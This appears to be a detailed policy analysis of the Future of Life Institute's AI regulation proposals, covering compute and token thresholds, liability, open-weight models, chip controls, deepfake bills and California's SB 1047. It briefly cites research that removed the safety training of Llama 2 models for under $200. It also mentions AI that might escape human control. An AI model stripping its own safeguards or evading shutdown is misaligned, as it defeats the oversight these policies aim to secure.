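FLI proposed several thresholds for identifying the "most advanced" models, and meeting any one of them would be enough to require an independent audit and a license. It still considered training compute the best single measure, but did not rely on it alone because developers could get around a single threshold. Its example thresholds were 10^25 FLOP of training compute, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, or a certain score on a test of capability or risk.

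The three numerical thresholds are related. For a standard language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula shows how differently the three thresholds behave:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Threshold crossed |
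|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Parameters |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Tokens |
| TinyLlama (early 2024) | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP | Tokens |

All three models would need a license even though they are below the compute threshold. The case for including Llama 3 70B, which a rule based on compute alone would have missed, is reasonable. Its training compute was not far short of the threshold, and Meta had trained a medium-sized model on an enormous amount of text, which is a good way to get strong performance from a model that is cheap to run.

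A small academic group in Singapore trained TinyLlama with about one five-hundredth of the threshold compute. Sixteen A100 chips running at full speed could do the work in about seven weeks. Nobody considered it dangerous. Its developers reached 3 trillion tokens by going through a smaller collection of text about three times, and FLI did not say whether repeated tokens count. By June 2024 Meta, Google and Microsoft had also released small models trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini could run on a phone.

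FLI wrote in a footnote that a compute threshold of 10^25 "would apply to fewer than 10 current systems". That count was plausible for the compute threshold alone. But FLI explains in the same footnote that the paper's thresholds generally use several metrics, set at roughly these levels, and the count leaves out every model that the parameter and token thresholds would add. A senator who relied on it would have badly underestimated how many models the proposal would cover.

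Beyond licensing, FLI used the same footnote to define which models a new information-sharing center would designate as "of national security concern", which ones would need testing in a secure government facility, and which ones developers could train only on chips with special security hardware. Taken literally, the footnote would have made a university group meet all of these requirements for a model like TinyLlama.

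FLI offered the figures only as examples, and it said elsewhere that it wanted to spare small developers unnecessary red tape. A drafter could fix the problem by making a large token count matter only above some minimum of compute. California's SB 1047, then before the state legislature, covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a minimum training cost. When thresholds are linked with "or" instead, each added threshold can only bring in more models.

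### Liability

FLI had asked for strict liability in April 2023 with a slightly muddled justification, and Tegmark had left it out in October. The 2024 proposal was better argued. Under it, developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, or of equivalent capability, would be strictly liable for harm. For models between roughly 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. AI built for a single field would remain under that field's laws.

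The middle tier would affect many more companies than the top one. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, small enough to run on a good laptop, uses about 7 × 10^23 operations in training. If such a model injured someone today, the victim would normally have to show what the developer did wrong, usually without access to the developer's test results. FLI's proposal would require the developer to produce those results and defend them, because the developer knows what testing it did. Plaintiffs would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

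For the top tier, FLI relied on an old category in American law, the abnormally dangerous activity. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage, however careful they were. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. A risk can be highly significant even when the harm is unlikely, if the harm would be very severe. FLI gave the example of a nuclear power plant.

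To show that the risk was foreseeable, FLI cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which "roughly half" gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The share ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on the question's wording, so FLI chose the upper end. It also argued that developers cannot eliminate the risk by being careful, since models show abilities that nobody anticipated. The danger can be both foreseeable and unpredictable, as FLI claimed, if the general kind of harm is foreseeable but the route to it isn't.

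The second condition, that the activity not be in common usage, is harder to meet. FLI said that training frontier models met it because only a handful of companies could afford to do so. But the *Restatement*'s commentary treats supplying gas and electricity as common even where a single company does it, since the mains and wires reach most buildings. A court could well see AI the same way, since ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users by 2024, although FLI could reply that it meant training models, not using them. Congress could avoid the question by writing strict liability into a statute, which is what FLI was asking for.

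Strict liability gives a developer a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, or to hold a model back. But it works poorly for the disasters FLI feared most, because a company can't pay for damage greater than its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction. FLI didn't discuss insurance or minimum assets. Preventing the worst cases would depend mostly on its licensing rules.

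FLI again wanted joint and several liability along the whole supply chain. It now also proposed a specific fix for Section 230, asking Congress to amend the definition of "information content provider" so that the operator of a generative AI system would count as the provider of its output, even when a user's prompt had led to it.

### Open models

Several companies, Meta above all, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and modify them. FLI wanted the government or approved auditors to test advanced open-weight models before publication. The auditors would assume that users could strip out every safeguard and retrain the model for new purposes. If the safeguards proved insufficient, the auditors could stop publication.

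This assumption was well founded. FLI cited work by Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish, who had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the largest, for less than $200 per model.

FLI's liability rule for open models was less clear. FLI wanted developers to take "all reasonable measures" to prevent others from retraining their models for illegal activities, and to pay for harm if they failed to. But the research FLI cited suggested that no measure then available worked. If so, a court might find that a developer who did very little had done everything reasonable, or that the only reasonable measure was not to publish the model. A few lines later, FLI wrote that developers should be liable if their model "was used to substantially enable illegal activities", which would make them liable whatever measures they took. Open-source developers who read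 the paper had reason to expect the strictest interpretation.

### Chips, biology and weapons

FLI supported the ENFORCE Act, a House bill that would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, restrict exports of AI systems as well as chips. FLI asked for an amendment so that publishing a powerful model's weights would count as exporting it. Otherwise, a company that needed a license to sell a model to a Chinese customer could still publish the weights online for anyone to download.

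FLI also wanted developers of advanced models to use chips that could prove their location and be switched off remotely in an emergency. BIS could license exports of high-end chips only if the chips had these mechanisms. FLI thought the government could then relax some controls, because it could distinguish a chip at a video-game company from one in a military training cluster. It was unusual for a safety group to support looser controls, which chip companies wanted.

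FLI wrote that the change would not be expensive because existing chips had the technical capability, through security modules like those that protect a stolen iPhone. But later in the same paper, it asked Congress to fund research into proof of location and remote shutdown. The security modules existed in 2024, but the complete system FLI wanted had not been built. FLI was working on a demonstration with a company called Mithril Security.

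On biological and chemical weapons, FLI wanted Congress to ban training AI models on the most dangerous research data and to require testing of powerful models in a secure environment proposed in the draft defense bill. It acknowledged that models had not yet significantly increased anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack. It also recommended protective equipment, medical countermeasures and ultraviolet disinfection, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

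The military proposals included keeping nuclear launch systems separate from the Pentagon's new AI-assisted command network. FLI also wanted Congress to turn the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, with "meaningful human control" replacing "appropriate levels of human judgment". Congress partly agreed on nuclear weapons. The defense act it passed in December 2024 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. FLI's paper doesn't deserve much credit for the provision, because members of Congress had been proposing stronger legislation since April 2023.

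Another military proposal was unrealistic. FLI wanted Congress to prohibit defense systems that fell short of the "five-digit accuracy", or 99.999 percent, that the Pentagon's former AI chief, Craig Martell, had said he needed. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system makes no more than one error in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a mistake, and they would have to repeat them for each kind of terrain, weather or target. Many useful systems, and many human soldiers, would fail. A fixed figure would also treat misreading a maintenance log the same as misidentifying a school.

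### The industry's answer

Large companies had never agreed about licensing. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency to license powerful models, while Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate risky uses instead. In September, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told the same subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. In December, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance with more than 50 companies, universities and other organizations to promote open development.

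Axios (2024) reported in February that a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent part of early 2024 meeting lawmakers and White House officials on behalf of startups. Within a week of the Roadmap's release, Axios (2024) found that Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator were visiting congressional offices more often, and that open-source groups were planning campaigns. According to Bloomberg Government, the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman represented both IBM and Andreessen Horowitz.

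Much of this work was less confrontational than the word "lobbying" suggests. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist of a software trade group whose members included Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said in ABC News's *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that his side was "pushing on an open door" because members wanted to learn about AI. Teaching them may have been more effective than arguing over bills, since people who explain a technology also influence which dangers sound plausible. FLI was trying to do the same with a much smaller staff. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people lobbying on AI in 2023 for all kinds of clients, including some who wanted more regulation.

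Opponents of FLI's program had three main arguments.

Critics said licensing would cost too much and, as Andrew Ng had argued at the December forum, keep out new competitors. FLI replied that the strictest rules would apply only to companies rich enough to train the most powerful models. This is a good answer if the compute threshold is high, but FLI's token threshold undermines it.

They also said that restrictions on open models would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. FLI answered that open weights helped competition less than supporters claimed. It cited David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, who argue that even very open models do not guarantee democratic access or meaningful competition. FLI preferred "public options", meaning government-funded models and computing that researchers could use under security controls. These would help academics but do little for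 a startup that wants to build a product on a free model and run it on its own machines.

The most difficult objection was that the science was too immature to support licensing. FLI conceded a good deal of this, writing that no established benchmark could determine a model's capacity for hazardous behavior without extensive testing on several measures, and that there was no reliable way to identify everything a model could do. FLI took this as a reason for caution, and proposed using compute as a stopgap and putting the burden of proof on the developer. But if no test can show that a model is safe, no developer could get a license, and the proposal would amount to a ban on new frontier models until the science improved. Someone who thinks these models could kill everyone might accept that, but FLI presented the proposal to Congress as ordinary product regulation, like that of airplanes and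 pharmaceuticals.

### The House and Ted Lieu

In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson appointed a bipartisan House task force on AI, led by two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Obernolte told Fox News in *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI* that its members had discussed whether to have "a new, broad-based licensing scheme as Europe has done" or to strengthen existing regulators. His description of Europe was inaccurate because the EU's AI Act does not require a license for general-purpose models.

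Lieu's position was initially close to FLI's. In January 2023 he wrote in the New York Times that AI "freaks me out" and that the country needed a dedicated agency to regulate it. That May he signed a one-sentence public statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But he never favored regulating all AI. In an early interview covered by MeriTalk, he said Congress could ignore most AI, which he compared to an ocean, but should deal with a small lake of AI that could destroy the world, kill people or harm society.

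By 2024 Lieu was working on something more modest. He told an Axios event in September that passing legislation would be difficult (Axios, 2024). In December the task force recommended relying mainly on existing regulators and proceeding in small steps, without a licensing agency. OpenAI and IBM praised the result, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. Lieu shared the task force with a Republican co-chair in a Republican House, and a report calling for licenses would probably have had no Republican support, so the recommendations do not show that lobbyists had changed his mind.

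Congressman Ted Lieu's later conduct fits this explanation. In November 2025 he used the same three categories as before and called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible (*REP LIEU TEDX TALK*, 2025). In July 2026 he and a Texas Republican introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way of shutting them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). This resembles the emergency power FLI asked for in July 2023, but it applies to finished models that misbehave, while FLI wanted to halt development.

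### What happened to the bills FLI supported

Apart from the ENFORCE Act, almost all the bills FLI named in June 2024 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). This was the one area where FLI had already written legislative language. The Future of Life Institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (May 2024) reviewed eight bills and suggested changes to seven. Its main complaint was that the sponsors had focused on people who make and share deepfakes and had been too lenient with the developers of the software.

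The NO AI FRAUD Act, for example, would have made companies liable for offering a "personalized cloning service", but only if the service's primary purpose was to imitate particular people. FLI wanted to cover any tool that could do so "without extraordinary effort". It also wanted to change the minimum damages from $50,000 per violation to $50,000 per injured party, because a company might otherwise argue that releasing one tool was one violation however many people it hurt. FLI's definition would have covered most capable image and voice generators, including those whose developers had tried to prevent abuse. FLI's amendment to another bill, on intimate images, was fairer because it would have let victims sue a developer only if the developer had intentionally or negligently failed to take reasonable measures.

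| Bill | FLI's position in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Pass, with open weights covered | Approved by a House committee in May 2024; no floor vote |
| NO FAKES Act | Pass, with developer liability made clear | Reintroduced in 2025 and revised in May 2026; not law at that point |
| AI Labeling Act | Pass | Died in committee |
| DEFIANCE Act | Cited with approval; amendments suggested | Passed the Senate in July 2024 and, in a new version, in January 2026; the House did not vote on it in 2024 |
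| NO AI FRAUD Act | Cited with approval; amendments suggested | Died in committee; its sponsor later joined the NO FAKES Act |
| Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act | Cited with approval; amendments suggested | Died in committee |
| AI Disclosure Act and DEEPFAKES Accountability Act | Amend to identify the model used | Died in committee |

Every bill in the table that had not become law expired when the two-year Congress ended in January 2025, and sponsors had to start again. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026) dates the latest version of that bill to May 20, 2026, more than two and a half years after senators circulated the first draft.

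Congress passed one deepfake law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators introduced it in the same week that FLI published its paper. The law omits FLI's main demand, liability for model developers, although 75 percent of respondents in polling FLI published in 2024 favored holding developers liable when people used their models for scams and deceptive political tactics.

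Licensing did not get a serious hearing until 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In October a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

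In the first week of December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Commerce was one of the two locations FLI had suggested. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The bill closely resembles FLI's 2024 design, but Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley had all proposed licensing in 2023, so Schiff could have got the idea from any of them.

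## 2024: California's SB 1047

California's legislature was already working on a frontier-model law when the four US senators published their Roadmap. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office described Congress as "paralyzed" and said California had an indispensable role to play. FLI supported the bill, although it was much weaker than what FLI wanted from Congress.

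In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it or help write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, and FLI was not one of them. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction that Ted Lieu had signed. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group working on AI policy, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues.

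### Covered models

SB 1047 applied only to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a new model as covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, would have fallen outside the bill. Meta reported that training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $3 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price that year, the computing would have cost about $93 million, so the model was below both thresholds. The bill would have covered a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Training it would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 operations (six times the parameters times the tokens) and, at Meta's efficiency, about 97 million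 chip-hours, which would have cost about $290 million.

Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, coverage also depended on the price of computing. If the rental price fell to $1 an hour before training began, the same run would cost about $97 million and the bill would not apply, although the model would be just as capable. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could revise the compute threshold each year. Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

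Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would become responsible for the result as a new covered model. On the assumptions above, that much computation would cost about $73 million. Fine-tuning that met the compute threshold would therefore nearly always meet the cost threshold too, so the $10 million figure, which Wiener cited to reassure startups, would rarely make a difference.

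Supporters generally read the bill as keeping the original developer responsible for copies with less fine-tuning. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of these copies. Their *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites OpenAI's statement that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The staff estimated that at roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training.

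The final wording defines a fine-tuned "derivative" as a copy that used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy altered for a few hundred dollars. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill still required developers' safety protocols to address later modifications.

### Duties and enforcement

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, create a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe testing procedures, shutdown conditions, and safeguards that would amount to reasonable care against "critical harm". The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state Attorney General, who could request the unredacted protocol.

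Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

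Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer would make that judgment without needing an official's approval, but the Attorney General could challenge it in court.

The shutdown requirement applied to training runs and to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down an open model on someone else's computer. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down a customer's covered model and would have had to check the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to train one. FLI had proposed similar customer checks in April 2023.

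From 2026, each developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and would publish a redacted report. It would also have 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident such as the theft of a model's weights.

The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. They protected employees, contractors and certain unpaid advisers who went to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This protection applied even if the model was too small to be covered and the company had broken no law. Companies also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

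A developer that broke the safety rules could be fined only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For the hypothetical model above, the maximums would be about $29 million and $88 million, small sums for a company able to train it. Courts' more serious powers were to award damages, including punitive damages, and to order a company to fix a dangerous model before any harm occurred.

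The bill also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but did not fund it. A 14-member consortium would draw up a plan for the cluster only if the legislature put money for it in the budget.

### What the amendments removed

Wiener and the committees rewrote much of the bill between February and August, partly because critics had found real faults. Under the early versions, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training began, that its model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist. Staff of the Senate's judiciary committee rejected that complaint in April. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that a developer unable to make the determination could still train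 the model under safeguards. In June the Assembly staff decided that the criticism had merit, and their committee removed the exemption.

More changes followed over the summer:

| Subject | Assembly committee version, June 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
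| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board to approve rules and guidance |
| Audits | From 2028, an auditor's certificate needed before release | From 2026, a yearly audit, but no certificate needed |
| Fine-tuned models | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold and $10 million |
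| Prices | Developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices | Dropped |

Wiener announced the most important concessions in August, including dropping the perjury provision and the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had suggested several of them and then became more supportive, as Fortune (2024) reported. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last two sets of amendments to August 19 and 22. Some critics did not account for these changes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists misleading claims about perjury, the "kill switch" and the range of developers affected.

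California negligence law already held everyone to the ordinary standard of reasonable care. The final bill specified what reasonable care meant for a frontier developer and let the state act before anyone was hurt.

The most important loss for FLI was the requirement for an auditor's certificate. Under the June version, a developer could not have released a covered model after 2027 without one. This was close to the certification by accredited auditors that FLI had recommended in April 2023, but weaker, because the auditor would have certified that the developer had obeyed the law, while FLI had wanted proof that the risks were under control.

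### FLI's part

FLI registered its support early. The Senate committee's analysis for its April 2 hearing lists FLI among 41 supporters and quotes three changes that FLI requested.

FLI wanted to remove the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes because it thought developers would find it very hard to assess in preliminary tests. It also wanted the bill to count property damage from weapons of mass destruction. The final bill kept the minimum and still required mass casualties for such weapons. FLI wanted the state, or auditors certified by the state, to check compliance, because large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The final bill required outside audits. FLI also warned that private donors could gain influence over CalCompute and asked for limits on them. The final bill allowed the University of California to take private donations for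 the project without such limits.

Of the three changes, FLI can claim some credit only for the audit requirement. The Senate committee's staff wrote that independent audits "may be critical", and the Assembly committee made them mandatory in June. But the staff raised the idea themselves just before quoting FLI, and the Assembly analysis does not attribute it to FLI.

FLI's earlier work also helped make the case for the bill. Both committees' analyses quote the pause letter at length and cite the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference FLI organized in 2017. The legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

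The Assembly committee's June list of supporters omits FLI but includes The Future Society, a separate organization. FLI probably just didn't send that committee a letter, since it kept campaigning for the bill. It is less clear whether FLI testified at any hearing or paid lobbyists in Sacramento.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) aimed most of its known work on the bill at the public and the governor. *SB 1047* (2024), an explainer FLI's outreach team published on August 20, answered nine common questions. It emphasized that companies would write their own protocols and that no available model reached the threshold. The explainer was largely accurate, but it went slightly too far in promising that developers would face no civil penalties without harm or an imminent threat, because fines for retaliating against whistleblowers required neither.

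Max Tegmark discussed the bill on the show *Rich on Tech*, according to the Future of Life Institute's *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk*. In September Anthony Aguirre wrote an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and told the Associated Press that compute was one of the best thresholds available for now. FLI also released two videos and asked its more than 43,000 newsletter readers to take action.

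FLI also paid for a full-page advertisement telling Newsom that the world looked to California for groundbreaking AI and that he could help make sure it was safe. The advertisement ended, "Protect the public. Protect innovation. Sign SB1047 today." It did not mention extinction, superintelligence or a pause.

FLI supported SB 1047, which would have been an improvement by FLI's standards but did far less than FLI thought necessary. On June 17, FLI asked Congress for a licensing regime for AI and strict liability. An Assembly committee heard SB 1047 the next day. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". It let developers decide whether to release a model and required only reasonable care.

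### The arguments over the bill

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Supporters also included Hollywood actors, labor unions and the National Organization for Women. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office to support the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

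**Open models.** The California Chamber of Commerce wrote that developers would have to build shutdown switches into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. The AI Alliance called some requirements technically infeasible in a statement included in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that he had limited key requirements to models the developer controlled and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

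This answers the complaint about shutdown switches but not the one about liability. The developer of an open covered model would still have had to take reasonable care to stop it from enabling a catastrophe, including after other people modified it. Because they could cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, a court might decide that publishing a sufficiently dangerous one was unreasonable. Supporters could say this was the right result. No open model had yet reached the threshold, but Meta had good reason to worry about its next models.

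Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also ran an AI startup, thought it would harm American innovation. Wiener answered that the bill imposed duties only on companies that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. He was right about the direct costs, and startups including Notion and Imbue supported the bill. But it could still hurt startups indirectly if it discouraged companies such as Meta from publishing models that the startups relied on.

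OpenAI also warned that companies might leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was based.

Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress said the legislature was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies", and that SB 1047 had more in common with *The Terminator* than with the real world (Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*). Senate staff had answered a similar complaint in April by pointing out that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction. Seven companies had also promised the White House in 2023 that they would test models before release, so the bill would partly have required what they had volunteered to do. Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, said the public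 could not accept "nice-sounding assurances" from companies (quoted in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*).

O'Boyle was right that no AI model had caused harm on this scale. Assembly staff thought it possible but unlikely that even GPT-4 could do so. Wiener based his case on the next generation of models, which would use about ten times as much computation and whose abilities nobody could know in advance. Given that uncertainty, requiring tests seems reasonable even if one expects them to find nothing.

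**State or federal law.** OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI so that companies would not face a confusing patchwork of state laws. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Trade groups said the National Institute of Standards and Technology was already writing testing guidelines. Wiener said he would support a federal law but getting one would be "an uphill fight" (Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024)).

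SB 1047 would have filled a gap until Congress acted. The bill gave way to any federal law that preempted it, and it required the state's audit rules to be consistent with federal guidance. A single national rule would be better in principle, since weapons of mass destruction and attacks on power grids are national problems, and FLI wanted one too. But more than two years later, Congress had still passed no general safety law for AI developers.

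### The votes and the veto

The state Senate passed the first version 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9. The bill's authors were all Democrats, but at least two Assembly Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for it. The Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

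Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill's scope depended on a model's size and cost. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He wrote that the bill also took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and instead applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

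Newsom did not accept all of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He wanted future rules to be based on stronger evidence. Fortune (2024) reported that he chose a group of experts led by Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to help develop them.

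In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) called the veto "incredibly disappointing". He said the bill had simply aimed to hold the largest companies to their voluntary commitments, and that the veto raised the risk of a disaster that could shut down the industry. In his view, the "furious lobbying" against the bill could only mean that the companies wanted to "be accountable to no one". He called for legislation at the state, federal and global levels.

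Aguirre understated how much the bill would have done. The companies had promised to test and secure their models, but had not agreed to pay punitive damages or to let a court block a release. He was also wrong that the lobbying had only one reasonable interpretation. Some opponents were mainly worried about open research. OpenAI's opposition does look bad coming a year after Sam Altman proposed a federal agency to license powerful models, but a company can want federal rules and dislike state ones.

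FLI also cited polls in which 77 percent of Californians and 80 percent of Americans supported the bill or its rules. Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 before the pollster described it, so the results depended heavily on the description.

### Whether the veto reason holds

Newsom was right that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of where they were used, but it also took risk into account. Size determined which developers had to run tests, but the tests were for specific catastrophic harms, and the safeguards required depended on the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter, wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it (Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*). That slightly understates the bill's requirements, since a company with a weak policy would have failed to meet the standard of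 reasonable care.

His complaint about basic functions is weak because the duties fell on the company that trained the model. A shop that used the model to answer customers' questions would have had none. His preference for rules based on use has the same weakness as Andrew Ng's at the Senate forum, since a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to a particular use.

Newsom had a stronger case on small models. President Biden's executive order used the same 10^26 compute threshold but set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no equivalent, although a specialized biological model could be dangerous even if it cost far less to train than a large chatbot. The Government Operations Agency could not have fixed this by lowering the compute threshold, because the bill would still have excluded models that cost less than $100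 million to train. The cost threshold reassured startups but made the bill less adaptable, which was one of Newsom's complaints.

Still, this is a better argument for widening the bill than for vetoing it. A law that covers only some dangerous models is worse than no law only if it makes people careless about the others, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would. Covering small models would also have put duties on small companies, which is hard to reconcile with his concern about curtailing innovation. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a transparency law whose main safety requirements also apply only to large developers, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. SB 53 requires much less of those developers, so he probably objected more to how much SB 1047 required than to which models it covered.

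## January to July 2025: the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

Donald Trump took office again in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. FLI had spent much of the previous two years asking a Democratic Senate for AI licensing and a new federal regulator, and few Republicans wanted either. By June, FLI was involved in a more basic dispute over whether states could regulate AI at all.

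### FLI in a Republican Washington

FLI's chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, had been general counsel to John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who became Senate majority leader in January 2025. Van Beek worked on Thune's 2004 campaign and followed him to the Senate in 2005, according to IAPP's *Jason Van Beek*. When Thune chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, Van Beek ran policy on consumer protection and investigations. That committee later wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium, which made Van Beek an unusually well-connected hire for FLI. But federal law bars well-paid Senate aides from lobbying the Senate for a year after they leave, so he may not have been free to approach his old colleagues himself before the vote.

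In March he wrote FLI's submission for the AI Action Plan, a statement of policy that the White House was preparing. Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, chose his arguments to suit his readers. Under his first heading, he promised to protect "the presidency from power loss", whether to an uncontrolled AI or to a rival authority. He also mentioned FLI's ties to Elon Musk, who was then a White House adviser. The main requests were:

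- a pause on developing AI that might escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves
- an off-switch in every advanced AI system, which would stop it automatically if it behaved dangerously and which only a person could reset
- an eventual ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion
- export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exception for open ones, and chips that would shut down unless their license was regularly renewed
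- reports from the Labor Department on AI's effect on jobs in each state
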